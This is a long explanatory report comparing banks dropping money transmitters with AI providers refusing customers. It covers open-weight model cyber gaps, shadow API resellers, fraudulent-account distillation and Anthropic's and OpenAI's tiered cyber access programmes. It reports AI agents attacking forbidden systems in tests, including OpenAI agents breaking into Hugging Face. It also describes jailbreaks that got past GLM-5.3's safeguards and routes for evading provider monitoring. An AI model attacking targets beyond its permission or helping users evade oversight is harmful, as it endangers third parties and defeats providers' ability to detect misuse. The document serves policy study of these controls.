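The two comparison studies differ largely because dropped customers had more alternative suppliers in one case than in the other. Operation Choke Point put pressure on some American banks, while others could still lend. But only a few large banks provide the services that exporters lost. Borchert and colleagues note that five banks account for 92 per cent of US banks' trade finance claims. In both studies, smaller companies struggled most to find a replacement.

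Money transmitters were probably in a similar position to the exporters. Most border banks in GAO's earlier survey limited or refused such customers, so a transmitter that lost one bank had fewer others to try. But transmitters can move cash if they have to, and cash can't easily replace an exporter's letter of credit. This would explain why some transmitters kept working after leaving the banking system, while many exporters exported less. This is an inference, because neither comparison study followed transmitters.

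### How much harder was the money to follow?

How much oversight is lost when a bank closes an account depends on what the bank could see before. In the invented example, Harbour Remit's bank saw cash deposits and wires to Nairobi, but not which client had sent $300 to which relative, because transmitters combine many small transfers and periodically settle the balance with their partners abroad.

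Harbour Remit still has its own legal duties after the bank drops it. It must record identifying details for transfers of $3,000 or more and report suspicious transfers of $2,000 or more, while banks' reporting threshold is $5,000. Most of its clients send less than $2,000, but Treasury officials told GAO that most transmitters ask for identification on smaller transfers too.

The main loss is therefore the bank's outside scrutiny of Harbour Remit, such as its question about the wires to Dubai. How much scrutiny remains depends on where the company takes its business.

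| Harbour Remit's new channel | Who can still watch the money | What becomes harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| An account at another bank | The new bank | Changes from past behaviour, until the new bank has built up a record |
| Meridian Transfer, a larger transmitter | Meridian and its bank | Harbour Remit's payments among the $240 million a year that Meridian sends |
| The founder's personal account | The founder's bank | The fact that the money belongs to hundreds of clients |
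| A courier who carries cash to Nairobi | US authorities, if the courier reports the cash on departure | Who receives the money, and whether it is a remittance at all |

Oversight would hardly suffer if Harbour Remit moved to another bank, but much of its activity would be hidden from oversight if it used a courier. A survey that grouped the last three channels as "outside the banks" or "alternative" would hide most of this difference.

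Governments and banks also disagreed about how well supervisors watched the transmitters. In the World Bank's survey, 11 of the 13 governments and 88 per cent of transmitters thought the sector had enough supervision, but only 13 of the 25 banks agreed. The governments were judging their own work, and the transmitters had an interest in saying yes. If the sceptical banks were right, a bank's own checks on a transmitter may have been the main protection rather than a useful addition to official supervision.

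GAO considered channels outside the banks generally less transparent and so more open to money laundering and terrorist financing. That inference is reasonable given how the channels work, though it is stronger for cash taken to Somalia than for cash driven to an American bank. But neither GAO nor the World Bank compared what supervisors knew about the same money transmitters before and after they lost their bank accounts.

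### Did crime rise?

There is even less evidence about crime. The World Bank and GAO asked about access to banks, and the two comparison studies covered credit and trade. None of them tested whether closures led to more money laundering or terrorist financing.

Counting suspicious activity reports would not settle the question. When a transmitter leaves a bank, the bank stops filing reports about it, so the number of reports could fall while crime stayed the same or increased. Counting prosecutions has a similar weakness, because investigators rely partly on bank records to build cases.

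Treasury officials told GAO that some Somali transmitters had moved money to help the terrorist group al-Shabaab. That explains why banks were nervous and why officials would want to see where the money went. But GAO did not link those transfers to the loss of bank accounts, so they are not evidence that the closures caused terrorist financing.

Closures could also have made some crimes harder. A drug dealer who wants to turn cash into a clean bank balance gains little from a transmitter that can offer only cash. But a smuggler who wants to move cash abroad unseen might find that transmitter more useful than before. The overall effect could go either way and could differ between countries.

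The closest thing to direct testimony about crime is about money transmitters and their customers as victims. Several transmitters told GAO that working in cash had increased their risk of theft, and some people who sent money to Somalia worried about having to carry cash to the shop.

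## Where do businesses refused by AI providers go?

A business that an AI provider turns away can buy from another provider, run an open-weight model, pay an unofficial reseller, get an account under a false identity or through a subsidiary, or do without AI. Good evidence exists about what resellers sell and how capable open-weight models are, but much less about how many users of either are businesses that a provider refused.

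Tern Systems, the invented software company in Auckland, cannot use Claude because a manufacturer in Shenzhen indirectly owns most of it. Its alternatives differ in how much of its work others could see and how good a model it would get.

| Tern's choice | Who could still monitor it | What Tern would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider | The new provider, without a record of Tern's past use | Little, if the new provider's best model is as good |
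| An open-weight model on Tern's own computers | Nobody outside Tern | A few months of progress |
| An open-weight model on a hosting company's computers | The hosting company, if it chooses to look | A few months of progress |
| An unofficial reseller | The reseller; the provider may see the requests but not that Tern sent them | Any certainty about which model it is getting |
| A false identity or a concealed owner | The provider, which would see Tern's requests under a misleading name | Nothing at first, and the account if the provider finds out |
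| Doing without | Nobody, since there is nothing to monitor | All of the model's help |

It matters little if nobody monitors Tern's warehouse software, but if a ransomware gang made the same move, a provider would lose its chance to notice an attack and close the account. Evidence about honest firms is therefore a poor guide to criminals, and vice versa.

### Another provider

A refused customer that moves to another provider is much like a money transmitter that finds another bank. The new provider can still monitor it, and the new model may be no worse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes scores for several American models. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41. On a set of hacking puzzles,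 GPT-5.5 scored about 70 and Opus 4.8 about 48. A security firm that lost access to Claude that month could have moved to OpenAI without giving up much, if OpenAI had accepted it.

Switching to another provider is harder when providers exclude the same customers. OpenAI's identity check required an ID from a supported country, so both providers would probably refuse a company run from Moscow. Providers can also restrict access at the same time. In the last days of June, Fable 5 was offline and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, so almost no business could use either company's newest models.

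An Anthropic executive said rivals might win the business of excluded Chinese-owned companies, but that was a forecast, and counting how many switched would require the rivals' sales records. Some customers can also use an older model from the same provider, as Legion LegalTech could with Opus 4.8, in which case the provider keeps all its oversight.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones in time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American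 open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap grows by a day each day that no better open model is released. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's files on 4 November, and a refused business choosing a model a month later faced a larger gap. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so the gap to models that providers keep for themselves or for selected partners may be wider.

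Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate of 4.4 months and converts it into something closer to a customer's experience. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it used data from the evaluator METR on the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For closed models, that length had been doubling every 5.5 months. The difference in task length is therefore:

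2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage a task of about seven hours. Tern would hardly notice the difference if it mostly wanted help with jobs that take a programmer an afternoon. But the same 4.4-month lag would matter more to Tern if progress sped up. If the length of task that closed models can manage doubled every three months, they could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as open models could.

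Models have been tested more specifically on computer security. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, with earlier American models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same model and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks and some long simulated attacks. One of the attacks was on a corporate network, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the gap for its successor, GLM-5.3, on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

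| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Overall ability | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Open models in general | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Computer security | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
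| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it judged that the gap was narrowing. It also warned that open models might not match the unusually large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Barry's figure for a later model could mean that the gap has widened again since that jump, or only that different tests produce different results.

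A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On the browser test, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, a little over half of Opus 4.8's score and well under half of Mythos Preview's 57 per cent. CAISI ran these tests with the American companies' outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get the models with them switched on. In a separate test of ten attack-writing tasks, GLM-5.2 refused none. A security firm that Anthropic has not approved for such work might therefore get more help from the weaker model.

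The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result reflects safeguards rather than capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and security tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks. The evaluation supports only a rough guess that the gap in biology is months rather than years.

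### What is lost when a customer runs its own model

When a customer uses Claude, Anthropic can watch for misuse, repair a weak filter, ban the account or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses those powers once it publishes a model's files. Users can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. A hosting company that runs the model for clients could still check who they are and what they ask, but a client that dislikes the checks can run the model on its own computers instead.

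The safeguards that come with the files may be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the research, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had already found that the previous version did not refuse to write attacks. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities too.

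A model months behind the best available can still do serious harm. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases. The authors estimate that such an attack costs $1,000 in computing.

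Honest businesses have good reasons to choose open models even when every provider would accept them, so a company that switches to one has not necessarily been refused. Their data stays in-house, and nobody can change or withdraw the model they have built on. Open models are often cheaper too. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

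### Did the 2026 restrictions send businesses to Chinese models?

The US order of 12 June 2026 could have been a natural test of displacement, because it took Fable 5 away from every customer at once, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the new model was winning praise in Silicon Valley while officials were still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that tried GLM-5.2 that week might have been replacing Fable 5, or it might only have been curious about the new model.

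Use of open models was high by the end of the summer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the previous two months a breakout period. Fireworks, which runs these models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume had probably grown since then.

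Most of this demand probably came from customers who could have bought a closed model. Fable 5 had been back on sale for seven weeks when the article appeared, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were better than the open models available in the spring. The June order may still have contributed indirectly if it led companies to keep an open model in reserve, as Stamos and Provos expected. Those companies would have been guarding against a future loss of access and may never have been refused themselves. The token count does not distinguish them from customers who wanted a lower price or from businesses that no provider would serve.

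### Unofficial resellers

Some services sell access to well-known models without the developer's permission, including in countries where the developer does not sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow APIs. The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. They found 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched other public code for the same services, and later for new ones, and identified a total of 17 services and 187 papers that used them.

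Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. This is fairly good evidence that regional refusals send legitimate users to resellers, and Zhang and colleagues decline to treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself. But people also had other reasons to use resellers. Official prices and payment methods put them off buying directly, and the resellers also sold DeepSeek's models, which users in China can get from DeepSeek. The sample consists of academic projects with public code, so the figure of 21 out of 92 does not describe businesses.

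The researchers then tested three of the services between September and December 2025. They requested eight models from each and compared the answers with samples from known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations (46 per cent), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised, and in another three they matched the advertised model poorly. When the researchers tried the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged a correctly labelled model 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 tests of correctly labelled models would produce about one false alarm.

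Buyers did not always get something worse. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. But a customer who paid a reseller to avoid using an open model could have received a poor one anyway. Two of the services answered requests for GPT-5 with what appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, and one of them charged the full official price.

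A model could pass the identity test and still perform badly through a reseller. The test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash every time, but the model answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through each of the three resellers, compared with 84 per cent through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's thinking time to save money.

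Customers could not judge quality by price. The paper's examples include services charging the official price, 9 per cent more, and about seven times the official price, but they illustrate particular kinds of deception and are not a market average. Customers also had little chance of getting their money back. The operators of 15 of the 17 services did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

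Resellers make it harder for AI developers to oversee how their models are used. A reseller can read everything its customers send, but the developer sees only the requests from the reseller's accounts, and sees nothing if the reseller secretly substitutes an open model. A reseller could screen its own customers, but one that hides its identity from them is unlikely to check theirs very closely.

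### Fraudulent accounts

The clearest case of refused businesses gaining access anyway involves three Chinese AI developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic gave no figure for access through the companies' foreign subsidiaries, which its ownership rule also excludes.

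None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Anthropic competes with them and supports tighter export controls, which the accusation helps to justify. Anthropic described its evidence in some detail, including data that matched particular staff at the companies and a campaign that fitted MiniMax's product plans, but outsiders cannot check the records.

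The number of accounts is a poor measure of how much a refused business can obtain. The 24,000 accounts were few compared with the 1.45 million Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025, but they averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. The developers bought much of their access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and also served other customers. Anthropic did not say who those customers were, and some may have been ordinary companies like Tern.

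The three developers would probably have hidden this work even if Anthropic had accepted them as customers, because Anthropic's terms do not let any customer do it without permission. The case therefore shows that refusal failed to keep determined businesses out, but it is weaker evidence that refusal made them hide their work.

The developers also gave up very little capability. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But because the requests ran through Anthropic's systems, Anthropic could study them, trace some to individual researchers, and detect the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic would have seen none of this if the same people had been running an open-weight model.

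Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December. Anthropic published its accusation nine months earlier, so it isn't evidence of how Moonshot trained that model. But if distillation helps, companies that get around a refusal may be improving the free alternative for everyone else a provider refuses.

### Do refusals explain the rise in AI-assisted attacks?

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), officials attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Malicious users evidently use two of the channels that a refused business might turn to.

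This does not show that refusals sent the attackers to open models. The NCSC did not report that they had applied to a provider and been turned down, and many criminals would never apply. Open models are also cheap, and nobody monitors a copy on a private computer. They had improved in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a month before the rise began. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists three things that had held criminals back: restricted access, high costs and a lack of reasons to change methods that already worked. Access played a part, but this evidence does not show how large a part.

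In some cases, the hacking tools probably matter more than the model. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a hacker conference in Virginia that attackers were getting good enough results from older models with weak safeguards, CyberScoop reports. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The use of older models is therefore not clear evidence that attackers have been driven away from newer ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thought the tools made existing kinds of attack faster and cheaper but gave typical attackers no new capability.

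Buying resold access is a somewhat better sign that a business has been excluded, because the buyer presumably wants a closed model and is not buying it from the developer. But it may only want a discount, or to keep its name off the account.

Attackers may also be avoiding the safeguards that apply after sign-up. A ransomware gang with an approved account would still face filters, monitoring and the risk of a ban. If it uses DeepSeek to avoid those, a provider could not bring it back by accepting more businesses. Providers' own records are little help in working out why attackers choose other models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use others precisely to avoid being seen.

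### Doing without, and the missing numbers

Refused businesses that do without AI leave the fewest traces. The exporters whose banks lost their correspondent banks sold less abroad and cut staff, which researchers could see in company accounts. The equivalent in AI might be a small security firm that tests fewer of its clients' systems because no provider will approve it for the work. Such a firm would produce no suspicious traffic and buy nothing from a reseller. Legion's lawsuit is the nearest thing to a documented case, but Legion lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

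To measure displacement properly, researchers would need a list of refused businesses, the reason for each refusal, and a record of which models each business used before and after. The figures above instead describe channels that refused businesses might use. Zhang and colleagues counted academic papers that used resellers, Cloutier and colleagues reported the traffic of a company that hosts open models, and Anthropic counted fraudulent accounts. Apart from the three Chinese developers, none of these sources established how many of the users a provider had refused. Anthropic's totals of banned accounts do not show where the account holders went afterward.

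The June order is a poor basis for a study because it left no comparison group. Anthropic's ownership rule is more promising. A company in Auckland with a 55 per cent Chinese parent lost Claude, while a similar company with a 45 per cent Chinese shareholder could usually keep it, unless that shareholder had control. Researchers with access to both companies' software spending could see whether the first company moved to OpenAI, rented an open model or spent less. The main difficulty, apart from getting the data, is that some owners may have sold shares to get below the limit.

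A study like that would cover only honest firms. Useful evidence about criminals is more likely to come from police investigations. For instance, messages or account records on a seized computer could show whether an attacker had tried a monitored model before turning to an open one.

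## How do AI providers admit risky customers by stages?

Security firms are hard for an AI provider to judge because their ordinary work looks like an attack. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI set up programmes that give these firms different levels of access. A firm that proves more about itself and protects its accounts better gets a model that refuses fewer requests.

### From invitations to applications

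Anthropic began by choosing who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Anthropic did not plan to put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

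Invitations spare a provider most of the work of telling defenders from attackers, because it can recognise well-known companies such as Apple without checking identity documents. But they reach very few customers. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose ones where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and for most of them it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A careful security contractor for a small hospital would not have qualified. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, at least a thousand times as many as it had admitted.

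Everyone else could apply to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program, which opened in mid-April. It was free, had a single level, and loosened the filters only on Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Some applicants got in quickly. A researcher at the security website AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes applying the same day a filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and passed the work to an older model. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. Both applicants got in and chose to write about it, so their accounts don't show how many others Anthropic turned down.

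OpenAI took applications from the start. Its models' success rate on hacking puzzles had risen from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). On 5 February 2026 it announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which required identity checks for access to its strongest security capabilities, as the AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026) reported. In April it began offering approved users versions of its models that refused less. OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos before restricting its own model, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa. In June only about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to CyberMaterial. In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two levels, Blue and Red.

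Anthropic also shares some of Mythos's ability without giving customers the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. The risk is much lower if the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. Since 21 August, large business customers have been able to have Mythos scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask it to write an attack. This approach reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a list of flaws would still help a criminal who obtained one.

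### Anthropic's three levels

On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing and the older programme with three levels of access. All three include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but they differ in how much security work the filters allow. For customers outside the programme, filters block most security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

The lowest level, Defense Access, is for people who protect systems. It covers responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a client's systems with permission to find weak points. It also covers writing the attack code these tests require. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Organisations can apply for any level, but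 individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the evidence required for each level of access. An applicant for Defense Access must verify its identity, describe its work and attest that it has basic account security, such as a second login step. It must also replace its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, long-lived keys will no longer be allowed.

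For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one proof in its own name. It can be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams called FIRST, authority to issue entries in the public catalogue of software flaws known as CVE, or a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must show all of the following:

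- business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

A company's own testing team must meet different requirements, including proof of a wider security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

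Red Team applicants must also attest that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic, run background checks on staff and have logins that a fake website cannot capture. The proofs make it harder to pose as a testing firm. The technical controls protect against theft of a genuine firm's access, and background checks make misuse by an employee less likely. Anthropic takes the applicant's word for much of this, though its software enforces some settings, such as the rules on keys.

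Specialized Access requires still tighter control of logins and devices. The applicant must prove that it is allowed to test such systems, and must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government". Existing Glasswing members move to this level. Anthropic expects most operators of power grids and other infrastructure to need only Defense Access.

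Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users and Specialized Access up to 25, while Defense Access has no default limit. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and exceeding it suspends the whole organisation's access under the programme. A firm with 73 Red Team Access testers and four administrators would have 77 users, and all of them would lose that access until the firm removed two.

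Approval covers a firm's independent research as well as its own systems, but each service it offers clients needs a second approval. The simplest case is a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude, then review the finished report and give it to the client. The client can't send the model prompts or see its raw answers. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for any that let the customer direct the model. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without approval.

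Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, Red Team Access in two weeks and a managed service in about one week. Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand, and Specialized Access has no target. A firm that applies for a higher level but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits for a decision. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm keeps any level it already has and access to all generally available models, and it can reapply after seven days. Tern Systems faces a much harsher refusal, because having a Chinese parent company bars it from using Claude at all.

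Harbour Remit's bank judged the firm partly by how it had used its account, but Anthropic's published requirements for Red Team Access do not include a period of good behaviour at the lower level. A firm can apply for the higher level straight away. This helps an established firm that needs access quickly, but a new firm gets no stated credit for a clean record.

### OpenAI's two levels

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and research into new flaws. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI publishes a list of which models refuse less at each level:

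| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

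Blue members get fewer refusals, mostly on older models. OpenAI is working to extend this to GPT-6 Astra, so a customer's access to a model can grow as the model ages, even if the customer provides no new proof.

The difference between Blue and Red is larger than it looks in the table. When OpenAI launched the two levels, it tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests for ordinary customers and 2.0 per cent for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to Red members, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue removes the outer filters, but OpenAI has also trained Sol itself to refuse such requests, including requests to attack live systems. These are OpenAI's own tests of models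 from August, and later models may behave differently.

Approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for chosen staff or projects. In most cases, Daybreak must also be turned on for the individual request. Suppose a bank's security team and its public chatbot use the same OpenAI account. If approval applied to the whole account, anyone using the chatbot would reach a model with fewer safeguards. Because Daybreak is off by default, the bank can enable it for the security team alone. Anthropic handles most company accounts in a similar way, but on its Team plan access applies to every user.

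OpenAI also bans members from reselling Daybreak, building it into a product or passing access to outsiders. Members may test someone else's systems with explicit permission. Security companies that want to put OpenAI's abilities into their own products must go through a separate partner programme, which can include firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

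Red customers need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. OpenAI first gave it to a select group of them and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. By default, API requests must come from a network that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen key is of little use on other networks.

The model also addresses the danger that an honest customer's AI agent attacks the wrong target, which checks on customers cannot remove. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports a new test that surrounds a hard task with systems that are easy to hack but forbidden. The previous model attacked one of these systems in 5.51 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent, and in none when it also had safety instructions.

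The two providers' levels compare as follows:

| Level | Who can apply | Main work covered | User limit | Target review time | Work for clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | None by default | Two days | Separate approval for each service |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing attack code | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer | Separate approval for each service |
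| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical infrastructure | 25 | None | Separate approval for each service |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, responding to break-ins, checking fixes | Not stated | Not stated | Only on systems the member may test, with no access for the client |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing and research into new flaws | Not stated | Not stated | Only on systems the member may test, with no access for the client |

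### A small testing firm applies

Brackwater Security, an invented firm in Bristol, has four testers. Shops and clinics hire it to break into their payment systems and report how it got in. Two of its testers have recognised certificates, its website describes its services, and its clients will vouch for it. It registered as a company in March 2026 and applies to both providers in December.

Brackwater asks Anthropic for Red Team Access because penetration testing is its whole business. It has no accreditation, so it must meet every condition for smaller firms, and it fails one because it registered only nine months ago. One founder has a credit in the CVE catalogue from a previous job, but the proof has to be in the firm's name. Brackwater could get Defense Access within about two days, but that does not cover attacking a client's systems.

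Brackwater might have failed even if it were older. If one tester were a freelancer who worked on a personal laptop, the firm could not truthfully attest that it controls all its devices. If the firm had a Team plan, it would have to move to an Enterprise or API account before applying for Red Team Access. It cannot correct a submitted application, though it can reapply a week after a rejection.

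The firm could wait until March, or it could look for a flaw in a widely used program and report it under its own name. Defense Access allows such research, and one recent CVE credit would meet the evidence requirement without the year's wait. This is a sensible way for a new firm to earn trust. But a credit mainly shows that the firm can find flaws, and a criminal group with a registered company could earn one too.

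Even after approval for Red Team Access, Brackwater could not start work for a client until Anthropic had also approved its managed service. The two reviews would take about three weeks in total if both met their targets. A clinic that wanted a test next Monday would hire someone else, or Brackwater would do the job without Claude.

OpenAI publishes fewer requirements. Brackwater's administrator applies through the product, describes the firm's abilities and planned work, and supplies whatever verification OpenAI requests. OpenAI's guidance on Daybreak sets no minimum age for a firm and doesn't list accepted certificates. The fact that Brackwater is only nine months old might not matter, or it might lead to a refusal without the firm ever learning why. If Brackwater gets only Blue, the August results suggest that the model will still refuse most of the work the firm's clients pay for.

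With Red, Brackwater could test its clients' systems without a second approval, if they gave permission. But if it set up its account wrongly, it might think OpenAI had refused it. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in the default project that comes with an API account, so the owner must create another project, enable Red there and use that project's key. If Brackwater later got GPT-6 Cyber, a tester at a client's office might have to connect through the firm's own network.

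A founder who applied alone for Blue instead would need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, and two TrustKey models of key do not qualify. The founder could not turn on the extra security for an account on the firm's verified web domain. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. As with OpenAI's other identity checks, support staff cannot override or explain a failed verification. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of its own technical mistake. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

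Meanwhile, Brackwater could download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run it without anyone's approval. If delays at the two providers push honest testers towards such models, the providers can't monitor the work they wanted to watch.

### Google, Microsoft and biology

When Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, it gave vetted defenders access first, Riley reports. Microsoft is mainly a sales channel in these arrangements. A business that buys Claude through Microsoft's cloud can apply for any of Anthropic's three levels, but Anthropic decides. The same applies to smaller resellers. *Cyber Safeguards*, which Cursor wrote for the earlier version of Anthropic's programme, tells users of Cursor's programming tool that any agreement is between them and Anthropic alone.

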